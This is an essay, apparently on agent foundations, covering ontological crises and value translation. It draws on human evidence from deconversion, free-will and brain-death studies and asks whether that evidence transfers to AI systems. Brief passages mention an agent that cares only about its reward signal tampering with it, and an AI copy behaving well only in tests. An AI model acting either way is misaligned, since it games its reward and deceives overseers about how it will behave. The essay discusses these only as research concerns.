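The runner with the sore knee knows what she wants, and knows that knees and finishing lines exist. Other people stop being sure that the things they care about exist. A nun who has spent twenty years trying to please God may come to think that there is no God. Her goal hasn't changed, and her judgement may be better than ever, but the goal depends on something she no longer believes in.

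An agent's *ontology* is the set of basic things in its picture of the world. An ontology shift becomes an ontological crisis when the agent's values no longer fit the new picture.

### Carrying a goal from one model to another

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. For this agent, temperature depends on how atoms move. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic or even clearly defined objects, so it can't use its old definition to work out how good a situation is.

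An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. AIXI does this by maximizing its reward signal, and de Blanc thinks people and other animals partly work this way too. He rejects the approach for machines because their designers care about the outside world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with it.

He proposes a translation instead. Suppose the agent has a scale of values U for the states in its old model. It needs a map φ that gives, for each state *s* of the new model, the probability that *s* corresponds to each old state *o*. The new scale is then

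U′(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* given *s*) × U(*o*)

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a second map, from the old model to the new one. He wants each model to be able to simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings. A program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

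He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It first believes that the corridor has four squares, then learns that there are five. The best result from ten runs matched each end with the same end as before, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle square with the old second and third squares, with a probability of about half each. So the agent still wants to stand at the right end, which is what most people would expect.

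The averaging matters if the agent cares about more than one square. If the four old squares were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones are worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. Colthurst (2013) objected that this kind of translation produces values that stay flat and then jump. That would happen if each new square had to match exactly one old square, but φ can divide a square between two others, so the values can change smoothly.

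De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It also gives an agent no way to recognize that something it valued never existed. Suppose the agent believes a silent, invisible ghost lives at the right end of the corridor, and goes there to keep it company. The agent then adopts a model with the same squares but no ghost. Both models predict the same movements and sensor readings, so the map matches "right end" with "right end, with ghost", and the agent keeps going there.

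### The change-collecting robot

De Blanc suggested finding out how people handle such crises. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, took this up in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012). He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its picture of the world contains coins, sofas, people and pets, and its goals refer to these. A prankster replaces this picture with modern particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of household objects as input, so when it is given particles it returns an error and the robot crashes.

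Dai thinks that people's values also refer to an everyday picture of the world, which contains Self, Other People and Dumb Matter. In that picture, pain is like a label attached to a person. Selfishness is also easy, because a person only has to treat the thing labelled "self" differently from everything else. An agent whose picture contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

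According to Dai, people learn physics without breaking down because they never replace their everyday picture of the world with it. They keep that picture and the values that go with it, and add rules about when to consult the physics, an approach Dai considers rather clever. For example, a nurse can learn which receptors morphine acts on, and use this to relieve a patient's pain, without ever deciding which movements of particles *are* the pain.

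Several commenters saw no crisis. One said that learning that apples consist of atoms hadn't made it hard for him to eat them, and another that applying morality wasn't a daily struggle. Someone asked for a concrete example of a serious problem and got two questions in reply: when can a foetus feel pain that matters morally, and which animals can? The everyday picture gives no clear answer to these questions, because a foetus isn't clearly either an Other Person or Dumb Matter.

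Another commenter described two weeks of depression after concluding that the universe had no meaning. He got over it by deciding that he cared about things because his genes and brain had made him someone who cares, and he said he was better off afterwards. This is one person's recollection, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that such crises never happen.

A more theoretical reply was that people's values don't need translating. The physical world causes a person's everyday picture of it, and she judges the picture, so the two steps together already give a value to every physical situation. Her perception does the job of de Blanc's φ. This works well for apples but badly when perception makes mistakes. If a visitor mistakes a lifelike waxwork for an injured man, the two steps imply that she values the waxwork as she would a man. She would say that she had been fooled, so her values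 must refer to something beyond the picture in her head.

### Rescuing the utility function

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the Löbian obstacle, argues in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that people should normally carry their values over to a new picture of the world. He imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and then discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members despair, concluding that the universe contains no heat, only particles bumping into one another. Others conclude that they have learned what heat consists of, and that a warm bath has as much of it as it ever did.

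On Yudkowsky's account, the scientists didn't discover that heat is unreal. The despairing members have added a demand of their own, that only heat with no parts can be valuable. They are tempted to add it because their feelings attach to the picture they were born with, and imagining tiny billiard balls doesn't make anyone feel warm. He advises them to picture warmth whenever they picture the particles moving. (Alex Turner and Quintin Pope make a similar observation about people who value diamonds.)

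Some rescues are harder. If the species had used one word for the heat of a fire and the heat of chilli peppers, it would learn that these are two different things and have to decide whether it valued both. Its members might also have believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and built a moral theory around it. If they then learned that caloric didn't exist, they could look for the nearest substitute, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky thinks it more sensible to go back to the liking for warmth that came before the theory. He recommends the same to someone who has defined goodness as whatever God wants and then stops believing in God.

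Yudkowsky acknowledges that going back has a drawback. Many people came to believe that everyone has equal rights because they believed God created all souls equal. Someone who throws out every conclusion that depended on souls might throw out equal rights too.

His principle is advice, not a prediction about what people will do. He accepts that an agent who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one who valued moving particles, so consistency doesn't determine which of them a confused person should become. He expects most people to find the second more appealing. Several real changes of belief bear on whether people do something like this without advice.

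### Is a whale a fish?

In 1818 New York required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in the state, to protect the public from contaminated oil. Samuel Judd bought three barrels of whale oil that nobody had inspected. James Maurice, an inspector, sued him for the penalty of $25 a barrel, and Judd replied that whale oil wasn't fish oil.

According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Maurice's lawyers argued that people commonly counted whale oil as fish oil, and quoted scripture in support. Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history and former senator, testified for Judd that a whale was "no more a fish than a man". The jury took fifteen minutes to find for Maurice.

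The law's purpose still made sense under the new zoology. Contaminated whale oil is equally bad for a buyer whether whales are fish or mammals, and nobody in court had to change what they wanted. They only had to decide what "fish" meant in the statute. The jury kept the common meaning, much as Dai's account would predict, and the legislature then settled the matter with a new law that limited inspection to fish liver oil. The judge treated this change as a sign that the old law had covered whales, and refused Judd a new trial.

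The case was easy because the jurors could accept everything Mitchill knew about whales' lungs and blood and still use "fish" for anything that swims in the sea. It shows that a new classification need not disturb people much when the old word stood for several things they can still point to separately.

### What remains after religion

Loss of faith looks like a much harder case. LessWrong's entry on ontological crises calls it a clear human example, in which a believer's goals become obsolete and she has to rebuild her preferences. Dai disagrees, arguing that if you take the gods out of a picture that contains gods, Self, Other People and Dumb Matter, most of it is still there, and that the change is tiny compared with moving to a picture made of particles.

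But the size of the change may matter less than whether the old concept still refers to anything. Modern physics still has a place for heat, but a former believer thinks God does not exist, so her devotion has nothing to move to. A commenter on Dai's essay described a further difficulty for a believer who cares about God's displeasure above everything else and uses other considerations only to break ties. If she stops believing in God, she has to live by considerations that had hardly ever decided anything for her.

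The psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and his colleagues looked for what remains, and reported the results in *Religious residue* (2021). Their first study compared current believers, former believers and people who had never been religious, among 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. As Young (2020), in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*, describes it, former believers scored between the other two groups on measures such as how helpful they considered themselves. In a second study, with 1,626 people, participants could give part of their payment to the charity Save the Children. Current believers gave most, former believers less, and people who had never been religious least. (Former believers were no more generous than believers with their time, though. Believers volunteered for more minutes of an extra survey than either of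 the other groups.)

The third study used yearly surveys of 31,604 people in New Zealand. In any given year, volunteers who left religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop.

Young points out that participants in the first two studies had to state their religious identity first, which may have reminded believers and former believers to be generous. People who leave may also never have been typical believers. Chen and Streib (2026), in *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, followed 502 people in Germany and the United States and found that those who left their childhood religion had scored lower on every measure of religiosity about eight years beforehand. If their values were already halfway between a believer's and a non-believer's, their later scores needn't be a residue of their former religion.

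Studies that follow the same people over time deal with part of this objection. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021), which used four waves of a survey of 2,071 adolescents and young adults, found that former believers kept some of their moral concerns, such as loyalty and respect for authority, and that these may fade with time. In The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values*, two of the researchers report the same pattern for three of Schwartz's values: security, conformity and tradition. For benevolence, former believers didn't differ significantly from people who had never been religious. The effect was strongest among former evangelical Protestants.

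Political views, by contrast, can shift past those of people who were never religious. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) studied 11,017 people in three countries and found that former believers were more liberal than believers and, in the pooled data, more liberal than people who had never been religious. Leaving a religion seems to push some people away from what they associate with it.

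Most of what these studies measured persisted after people left religion, then weakened slowly. This fits better with a gradual loss of habits and friendships once a person stops going to church than with generosity that depended on a belief in God, because the reason for that generosity would have vanished with the belief. Some negative religious beliefs also linger in people who have left, as Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) describe in *To Hell With the Devil*.

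A commenter on *Which values are stable under ontology* argues that results like these are inevitable. On this view, a believer who values faith itself will refuse to give it up. One who values something that came with faith, such as a sense of purpose, can pursue it directly after losing her faith. Any other believer never valued faith and only thought that God existed. The argument fits the volunteers in New Zealand, but it is as hard to refute as the claim that people always keep some deeper value. It also leaves out the nun, who may have valued pleasing God and believed sincerely, and who changed her mind because of the evidence. Her wish to please God no longer applies to anything, so that part of her values has broken, even if she goes on nursing the sick. Questionnaires about generosity and tradition wouldn't detect the loss.

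### Free will and cheating

Many people think that we can blame someone only if he could freely have done otherwise, and that physics or genetics rules this out. Yudkowsky lists moral responsibility among the things that need rescuing. If people don't rescue it, we would expect their morals to get worse when they stop believing in free will.

In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler tested whether people cheat more after reading arguments against free will. Thirty students did mental arithmetic on a computer, after hearing that a fault in the program would display each answer unless they pressed a key. Those who had just read a passage against free will let the answer appear more often than those who had read a neutral passage. In a second experiment, people who had read statements in favour of determinism overpaid themselves for their performance on a test. *Does eroding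 belief in free will cause cheating?* (2013), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, criticises the many writers who cited the paper as proof that denying free will is bad for society. It compares their argument to the creationist one that people shouldn't accept evolution because of its effects on morals.

The result didn't hold up. FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three failed replications and no successful ones, although two of the three come from the same project. In the first, by Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla in 2015, participants may have found the passage too hard to follow. So Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues used a clearer passage and a better questionnaire in *Many Labs 5*, with 621 participants. The passages changed neither people's belief in free will nor how much they cheated.

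A later meta-analysis by Oliver Genschow and colleagues, including Schooler, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. It found that reading arguments against free will weakens people's belief in it, but found no evidence that this changes their behavior.

Nobody's sense of responsibility broke down in these experiments, but the experiments put little strain on it. A student who reads a page by a scientist hasn't replaced her picture of the world. She probably believes a little less in a statement about free will and still sees cheating as cheating, which is the combination Dai describes. To learn what happens when someone gives up a category, we need to study people who have spent years trying to do so.

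### Monks who deny the self

Tibetan Buddhist monks study arguments that there is no lasting self, and meditate on them. Parfit, who reached a similar conclusion by philosophical argument, wrote that it made his own death seem less bad and made him care more about other people's lives. If the monks' beliefs changed their values in the same way, they should fear death less than other people and be more generous.

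*Death and the Self* (Nichols et al., 2018) compared Tibetan monks with lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners. The monks denied most strongly that the self continues over time, but they also feared death more than any other group and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer.

This doesn't show that the doctrine makes people afraid. The study compared groups at one time, and monks also contemplate death more than lay people do, which might keep the fear vivid. Many Buddhists would add that the doctrine denies only an *unchanging* self. A stream of connected thoughts and feelings remains, and someone could reasonably dread what will happen to it.

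Still, the monks' concern for themselves doesn't seem to have changed to match what they believe. It apparently stayed attached to their old picture of the world. This fits Yudkowsky's explanation of the despair over heat, which is that feelings attach to the picture we are born with. The monks' case is evidence against the idea that people automatically revise their values once they understand the world better. Parfit's experience suggests that a person can sometimes revise their values this way, though he may have been unusual, and he was reporting on himself.

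### Death after the ventilator

In all these cases, people could carry on with their lives without settling the question, as a monk can without deciding what the self is. But doctors in the 1960s had to decide whether certain patients were dead.

Until the middle of the twentieth century, when a person's heart, breathing or brain stopped for good, the other two soon stopped as well, so nobody had to decide which one defined death. Ventilators then made it possible for a patient's heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped functioning, and hospitals had a growing number of such patients. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting them as dead. The committee argued from practical problems rather than from a discovery about what death is. It said that caring for these patients burdened families and hospitals, and that the old criteria caused controversy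 when surgeons wanted organs for transplants.

A 1981 model law, which most American states adopted in some form, counts a person as dead if either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. Legislators patched the old definition by decree, keeping the test of circulation and breathing and adding the brain test for patients on ventilators.

The legal definition of death can differ between states. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead by the brain criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, which exempts people with religious objections from that criterion. She remained a patient there, on a ventilator, until 2018, while still legally dead in California.

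The public didn't simply adopt the new category either. Siminoff, Burant and Youngner (2004), in *Death and Organ Procurement*, described three severely brain-damaged patients to 1,351 people in Ohio and asked whether each was dead and whether they would donate the patient's organs. About 86% classed the brain-dead patient as dead, but about a third were willing to donate the organs of at least one patient they had classed as alive. The law allows donation only after death, but these people seem to have cared about something else, perhaps whether the patient would ever wake up.

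So a category that people had relied on for thousands of years stopped working within about two decades, because a machine had separated things that used to occur together. Dai doubts the human method in cases like this. He thinks adding rules to the everyday picture will hardly work if people one day have many copies of themselves running on strange hardware, or merge into group minds with no clear boundaries.

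One of his commenters gave the example of equality. Suppose a town of a thousand people is voting on a new road, with 400 in favour and 600 against. One supporter makes 300 copies of his own mind. The road wins by 700 to 600 if each copy counts as a person, but loses if the supporter and his copies count as one voter. "One person, one vote" doesn't settle which count is right, because nobody who believed in it had ever met a person who could be copied. The town could pass a law about copies, as states passed laws about death, but it would first have to decide whether the copies could vote on it.

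## If people get by without a solution, is there still a problem to solve?

Anyone might have to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, though no town has yet had to count copied voters. People take the ten without thinking, but the program that Demski and Garrabrant describe takes the five. This contrast is probably the best evidence for the dissolution argument, so it matters exactly where the program goes wrong.

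### Why the program takes the five

The program takes the ten by default, and takes the five only if it proves that the five brings more. The misleading sentence, P, is "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". Proving P would make the program take the five, which would make P true, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof.

Everything the program proves is true. Its mistake is to use a true "if" statement to predict what it would get by taking the ten. More computing time doesn't help, because P stays true as long as the program takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*.

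The problem can arise even without the rule that the program takes the ten by default. Suppose the program instead acts on the first proof it finds about either bill, starting with the shortest. It takes the ten in the simple case, because the payoffs are easy to prove. But if the payoffs depend on a long calculation that always gives the same answer, a proof that isn't spurious has to work through the calculation. A spurious proof can skip it, so the program may find the spurious one first.

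Uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the path on the left, worth $5, although the path on the right is worth $10. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and the damage would cost it $1,000 in other ways. The agent therefore expects to lose $990 if it goes right, so it goes left. That estimate is accurate for the rare occasions when it does go right, but the loss comes from the damage, so the estimate is a poor guide to what an undamaged agent would get by going right.

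A programmer could force the agent to try each option now and then, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what the right-hand path is worth. Demski and Garrabrant use the example of a security guard to show the limits of this. In a world where everyone occasionally acts at random, a guard who steals once at random may lose nothing, since an interviewer couldn't have foreseen the theft and might not think it worth punishing. The guard would learn that stealing is profitable, but an interviewer who was a good judge of character would never hire a guard who stole routinely.

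People's uncertainty about what they will choose can explain at most part of how they avoid all this. A man who has ordered soup every Friday for twenty years knows that he will order it again, and he also knows that the waiter would bring fish if he asked for it. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that a person who is certain of taking the ten might make an absurd prediction about taking the five, such as "I'd have to be blind". This does her no harm, because she still sees that the five is worse. The program makes its absurd prediction about the ten, so it takes the five.

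The man in the restaurant seems to imagine a different order while holding everything else fixed, as if he stood outside the situation. The same habit strands Parfit's traveller, who reasons that paying once he is home would only cost him money, so the driver predicts that he won't pay and leaves him behind. This method works for choosing a meal or a banknote, but it fails when someone else has already acted on a prediction of the choice. People who get the lift must therefore be using another method as well.

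People sometimes make a milder version of the program's mistake. A woman who is sure she would freeze if she gave a speech never gives one, so she never finds out whether she is right. But her belief may be false, and one successful speech could correct it.

Critics are right that people don't take five dollars instead of ten because of Löb's theorem. Demski and Garrabrant accept this and still want to know how people avoid the mistake. They compare themselves to a theorist analyzing a program that a programmer friend says is too slow for anyone to run. The theorist studies it only to understand something that also affects the programs people do run.

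MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the conclusion of the series that introduced these problems, raises the worry that researchers are using the wrong basic concepts to think about agency. It rejects the idea that future AI systems will fail by being "too Bayesian" or by reasoning in formal logic. On this view, the program that takes the $5 instead of the $10 is a symptom of bad concepts, and the fact that people take the $10 is a reason to look for better ones.

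### The same problems in ordinary life

John Wentworth's *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* starts from cases where people have more trouble. The table lists some of these cases with the matching problems.

| In ordinary life | For an embedded agent |
|---|---|
| Playing a mindless computer game while wishing you were working | Parts of one agent want different things |
| Drinking to lose your inhibitions | An agent changes itself on purpose |
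| Outgrowing a promise you made when young | A later self doesn't share the earlier one's goals |
| Coming to believe a story because you need others to believe it | Others can partly see how the agent works, so it changes itself |
| Switching your political position after half an hour's argument | An agent hasn't worked out everything its beliefs imply |
| Not launching missiles because the enemy would launch his | A choice depends on something that never happens |

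These problems can also combine. A man gets drunk partly because it gives him an excuse to do what he already wanted to do. The next day he sincerely regrets it, perhaps because his friends disapprove, and the following weekend he does it again. It isn't clear whether his drinking or his regret reflects what he values.

The drinker keeps his job and most of his friends. Wentworth thinks that handling such difficulties one at a time produces a tangle of patches, and that a theory should deal with their common source. But people already live with a tangle of patches, including deadlines, apologies, drink-driving laws and friends who take the car keys. The essay is convincing about where the difficulties come from, but less convincing that patches are a bad way to handle them.

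The commenter who told Wentworth that common sense already handles most of these difficulties was drafting a summary of the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research. The host of the podcast TalkRL describes Rohin Shah as the newsletter's editor and main contributor.

When Wentworth replied that nobody knew how to build common sense into a machine, Shah answered that people aren't born with it either. Toddlers often take things too literally and learn not to. Common sense also helps with prediction. If a friend complains that a restaurant gave her "a million packets of hot sauce", someone with common sense will better guess how many are in the bag.

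Wentworth replied with an example. Suppose a machine's goal is to do whatever someone types on a certain keyboard, and a cat walks across the keys. The machine may know that a cat produced the letters, but its goal gives it no reason to treat them differently. Shah said the question was whether the machine would use its common sense, and he hoped that training could produce machines that do. This was a prediction about how training would turn out, and he accepted that it might not hold for systems of unlimited power.

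A waiter who saw a cat walk across the order pad wouldn't treat the marks as an order, because he knows what orders are for and wants to serve the customer. Both sides assumed that people have this competence and disagreed about whether a machine would acquire it without a theory, so neither explained how people do it or how far their competence extends.

Wentworth gave a reason to expect that there is something to explain. He suggested that when people reason well by intuition, someone can probably find mathematics that captures the intuition, as game theory did for strategy and information theory did for information. These examples are encouraging, but they leave out intuitions that nobody has formalized, such as a cook's sense of when a sauce needs salt.

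### Is intelligence more like momentum or fitness?

In an exchange on this question that began among AI safety researchers in 2018, a sceptic of agent foundations thought that intelligence was more like fitness in biology than momentum in physics, and that researchers in agent foundations treated it like momentum. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it. Fitness is essential to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation that gives an animal's fitness in terms of its traits, because the answer depends on the whole animal and its whole environment.

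He cited people as evidence because human intelligence is messy but still works. He conceded that people do well at many things evolution never prepared them for, such as physics, which could suggest a simple underlying principle. But an animal can thrive in a new habitat even if its fitness is no easier to formalize there.

The sceptic's essay was prompted by a conversation with a friend, who objected that he tolerated contradictions in his moral views. The friend said this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and accepting it as an axiom, even though 51 is 3 × 17. The sceptic replied that morality was more like taste in food. The friend then argued that the contradictions would break the sceptic's thinking if he had a vastly larger brain. The sceptic doubted this, because a much smarter mind might be as disjointed as a human one, and there may be no single correct way to scale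 a person up.

A MIRI researcher replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that this hardly mattered. Biologists can't write down an animal's fitness, yet they have built theories on the concept, including kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Animals breed without a theory of evolution, but biologists want one because it explains why living things are so alike and where their parts came from. Similarly, the fact that people make decisions successfully without a theory doesn't show that there is nothing for a theory to explain.

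A third participant asked what such a theory would be good for. Someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should probably study what happens when an animal takes one, rather than study evolution. He thought that only very precise theories can support long chains of further work. A programmer can add two numbers without thinking about circuits because the layers beneath her code almost never fail. Evolutionary theory supports short inferences, such as that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, but errors build up in longer chains. If each step holds 90% of the time, all five steps in a chain hold only 59% of the time.

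The MIRI researcher answered that the theory of evolution lacks everyday uses more because evolution is slow than because the theory is vague. He said that anyone who sent seeds to another planet so that their descendants could live there in a million years would need to know a lot about evolution. He also thought that one could argue that a system is safe from a few very likely assumptions, without predicting everything the system does.

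They disagreed more deeply about ideal cases. Einstein learned a great deal by imagining what happens near the speed of light. The sceptic doubted that anyone could have discovered evolution by imagining a perfectly fit animal that lived forever and had endless offspring, and he suspected that "perfect fitness" is meaningless. If "perfect rationality" is meaningless too, we may learn little about people, or any other agent that could exist, by studying ideal reasoners.

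The MIRI researcher partly agreed. He said that agent foundations had inherited the ideal reasoner from decision theory and was trying to take it apart and fit it into the physical world. Logical induction, which treats probabilities as market prices, describes a reasoner that improves as it gets more time to compute. The sceptic replied that if the ideal is incoherent, adapting it to the physical world won't achieve much. The other side answered that ordinary people already benefit from using parts of the ideal, such as when they calculate the average payoff of a gamble.

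Years later, the sceptic wrote that he had become more optimistic about agent foundations as the study of how idealized agents deal with one another. He still didn't think the behaviour of agents with unlimited computing power was very relevant.

The MIRI researcher's analogy shows that there can be something to explain even when people get by without a theory, but not that a single theory would explain it. Evolution is a single process that explains both the wings of birds and the roots of trees. But if people cope with being predicted through guilt, with forgetting through diaries and with death through statutes, the explanation might be a list of unrelated tricks.

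### Three explanations for getting by

People may succeed because evolution and culture have built solutions into them. MIRI takes a similar view of the brain as a whole, which evolution produced by brute-force search without relying on the theory. A person with a conscience can keep a bargain without knowing why consciences are useful, just as a bird can fly without knowing aerodynamics.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that shows what a built-in solution might have to do. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob, who is in another room. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high. He knows how Alice reasons and does best by being accurate. Alice loses *p*² dollars, so she wants Bob to think the card is low.

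If Alice draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it and 25 cents by hiding it, if Bob then thinks high and low are equally likely. But if she shows every low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar each time she draws a high one. On average she loses 50 cents by showing her low cards and 25 cents by never showing any card. She does better if she can keep to a rule of never showing her card, even when breaking it would help her.

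Press officers follow a rule of always declining to comment on a minister's health, even when she is well and a denial would be useful. If a spokesman denied that she was ill whenever she was well, and declined to comment only when she was ill, reporters would learn of every illness. Updateless decision theory also recommends always declining, because that is what he would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether people implicitly do something like this to get good results in decision problems. The spokesman may only be following office custom, but somebody had to discover the custom and other people had to copy it.

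They add that updateless reasoning makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. Nobody can do that, and customs also leave cases out. The spokesman's rule, for example, doesn't cover what he should do if a false rumour that the minister is dead starts a riot.

Another explanation is that ordinary life seldom poses the hard cases. Nobody has met an exact copy of herself, most people judge our characters only somewhat better than chance, and nobody can rewrite his own brain overnight. People would then get by because their reasoning has rarely been tested. This explanation comes closest to the dissolution argument, but it implies that people are safe because of their surroundings, which can change. Within a few decades, ventilators made it hard to decide when some patients were dead, though doctors reasoned no differently than before.

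The remaining explanation is that institutions solve much of the problem for people. Courts enforce contracts on people who have changed their minds, banks lock up savings, and gossip gives people who feel little guilt a reason to be honest. A person who relies on these hasn't solved the problem alone. If this is the main explanation, the success of people in settled societies is weak evidence about how well a heuristic agent would manage by itself.

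### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different things when circumstances change.

| Change | Built-in solutions | Hard cases are rare | Institutions do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts, banks and reputation disappear | People cope about as well | People cope about as well while cases stay easy | People cope much worse |
| A familiar problem takes a harder form | People cope if it resembles cases that shaped their feelings or customs | People cope badly | People cope only if an institution covers it |
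| People move to a society with different laws | Little changes | Little changes unless hard cases become more common | Success changes with the laws |

The choice between the two banknotes fits a built-in solution best. People take the ten without help from any institution, even when they are sure what they will choose. The evidence looks mixed for cases where others predict our choices. Strangers who had talked for half an hour predicted each other's choices somewhat better than chance, which fits the idea that feelings show. But many people also gave up a dollar because of a prediction by an AI that didn't exist, so if they were using a built-in solution, they were using it in the wrong situation.

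The evidence for institutions is stronger in the case of self-trust. Customers of the bank in the Philippines saved more after it offered them a locked account. But when other savers had to choose their own penalties, more than half of those who opened an account defaulted, so an institution helps only if it is well designed. Changes in people's picture of the world fit the second explanation better. Most new discoveries don't change everyday categories, and when one did, legislators had to step in.

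Long-term value drift doesn't clearly fit any of the three, because it isn't clear that people handle it successfully. Most of them let their values change and are content afterwards, which could be a solution or a failure that no longer bothers them.

Clean tests will be hard to run. An experimenter can have two strangers interact without a contract, but she can't remove what they have learned from a lifetime of using contracts. Institutions also depend on the feelings they are supposed to replace, since courts need honest judges. In the hardest cases, such as those with an almost perfect predictor, experimenters have mostly had to lie to participants.

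The number of people who keep their promises doesn't settle the question either. They have inherited much the same feelings and live under similar rules, so a million of them are closer to one test of heuristic agents repeated many times than to a million separate tests. Agents with different feelings, or none, would be more informative.

### Failures that nobody notices

Most of the evidence that people get by is their own impression that they do. Suppose 20% of people lose something because of one of these problems, but only one in ten of those losses is noticed. An observer would then count failures in 2% of people.

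People notice some failures more often than others. A person who falls for a money pump can see that she has lost money. But an applicant rejected because of his manner is told only that someone else was more suitable, and the unreliable people in Soares's essay blame their losses on bad luck. A landowner who has lost his youthful ideals may not consider it a loss at all. People will therefore mostly report failures like the money pump, and problems with prediction and value drift will look rarer than they are.

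The people and customs available for study are also the ones that lasted. Families wiped out by feuds left no descendants to interview, and a village whose customs made trade impossible may have emptied long ago. If ten societies tried ten ways of handling broken promises and two survived, a visitor would see only two societies that handle them well, and could easily conclude that broken promises were never much of a threat.

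Another participant in the exchange about momentum and fitness brought up cryptography as a precedent. People used secret writing for thousands of years with little or no theory. In the 1580s Mary, Queen of Scots, wrote to conspirators in a cipher she trusted, while the English government's codebreaker read her letters. She learned this only when it led to her trial and execution. People who used ciphers would mostly have been satisfied with them, because a broken cipher looks the same to its user as an unbroken one.

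A critic can fairly object that if every success might hide a failure, no amount of human competence would ever count against agent foundations. The answer has to be that hidden failures show up when someone makes the right comparison. Customers who were never offered a locked account had no particular reason to think they were saving badly. The experiment showed that they would have saved more with the offer, though it couldn't show that all of them would have been better off.

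Value drift is harder to study this way. An experimenter could randomly offer young donors a binding pledge and count what they give over the next thirty years. The group offered the pledge would probably give more, but some of its members would by then regard the pledge as a mistake, and some of the other donors would be glad they had never signed one. The experimenter would still have to decide whether to judge the result by what the donors valued at twenty or at fifty.

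## Do the findings about people carry over to AI systems?

Researchers can restart an AI system from the same saved state repeatedly to see whether its values change each time, but they cannot raise the same person twice. AI systems may also become the first capable agents whose feelings are unlike ours, or who have none, so studying them could eventually show how much of people's success depends on being human. Designers currently know much more about people than about such agents, and they have to decide how far to rely on what they know about people.

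### Minds that already exist

In 2022 two AI safety researchers argued that their colleagues were neglecting the best evidence available, which is human minds. They discussed the standard puzzle of how to build a machine that wants the world to contain as many diamonds as possible. One approach starts from a version of AIXI and looks for a utility function that would keep picking out diamonds however the machine's model of physics changed. They suggested first asking whether any existing mind cares about diamonds. Some people do, because of their genes and experiences. So at least one process can make a mind care about a kind of object in the world, even though nobody can yet describe that process. There is no similar guarantee that a version of AIXI can be made to care about such objects.

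They also expected AI systems to acquire values much as people do. On their account, evolution gave people brains that learn rather than particular values, and each person's values grow out of what the brain learns from experience. If training shapes an AI system in a similar way, how someone came to care about diamonds is better evidence about AI than any theory of how to write a goal into an ideal maximizer.

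Unlike the dissolution argument, this one assumes that there is a problem. On this view people have a working solution, and researchers should find out what it is.

One commenter replied that he knew of nobody who values diamonds for their chemistry. Laboratory-grown diamonds support his point. They are the same carbon crystal as mined ones, yet some buyers pay much more for a mined stone, presumably because they want something rare or traditional. So people are not an example of minds with the goal in the puzzle, though they are still an example of minds that care about things outside their own heads.

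Other commenters thought that people's good behaviour depends on their limits. Human values look stable because people can't change themselves much, and if they could rewrite their own minds, they might not keep the values they have now. People also have roughly similar amounts of power, which keeps them in check. They treat animals, which have much less power, far worse than they treat one another. Someone who had always been able to destroy any opponent would probably not grow up to be kind.

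The defenders answered that no bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamics that keeps birds in the air also works for aircraft that can. They argued that it is too early to say that whatever makes some people care about the weak would fail in a stronger mind, because nobody yet knows what it is. They added that some people care deeply about animals, and that a designer would only have to reproduce one such mind, not the average human mind.

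That is a fair reply to anyone who claims that the human mechanism can't scale up, but it gives little reason to expect that the mechanism will. Engineers who wanted to fly near the speed of sound had to solve problems that birds never face, and they could not have learned the solutions by watching birds.

### Five differences between people and programs

An AI system is a file, so anyone who has the file can run another copy and use it to predict what the system will do. The driver in the desert could judge the traveller only by his face. With a copy of the traveller, he could stage the ride home 100 times and count how often the copy paid. If it paid 90 times, he would know its usual rate to within about six percentage points. The copy would have to be unable to tell a test from a real ride, because otherwise it could pay only in tests. But then the original can't tell either, and he has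 to consider that he may be the copy. If he is the copy, paying gets the original his lift. So even a causal reasoner might pay, if he cared what happened to the original.

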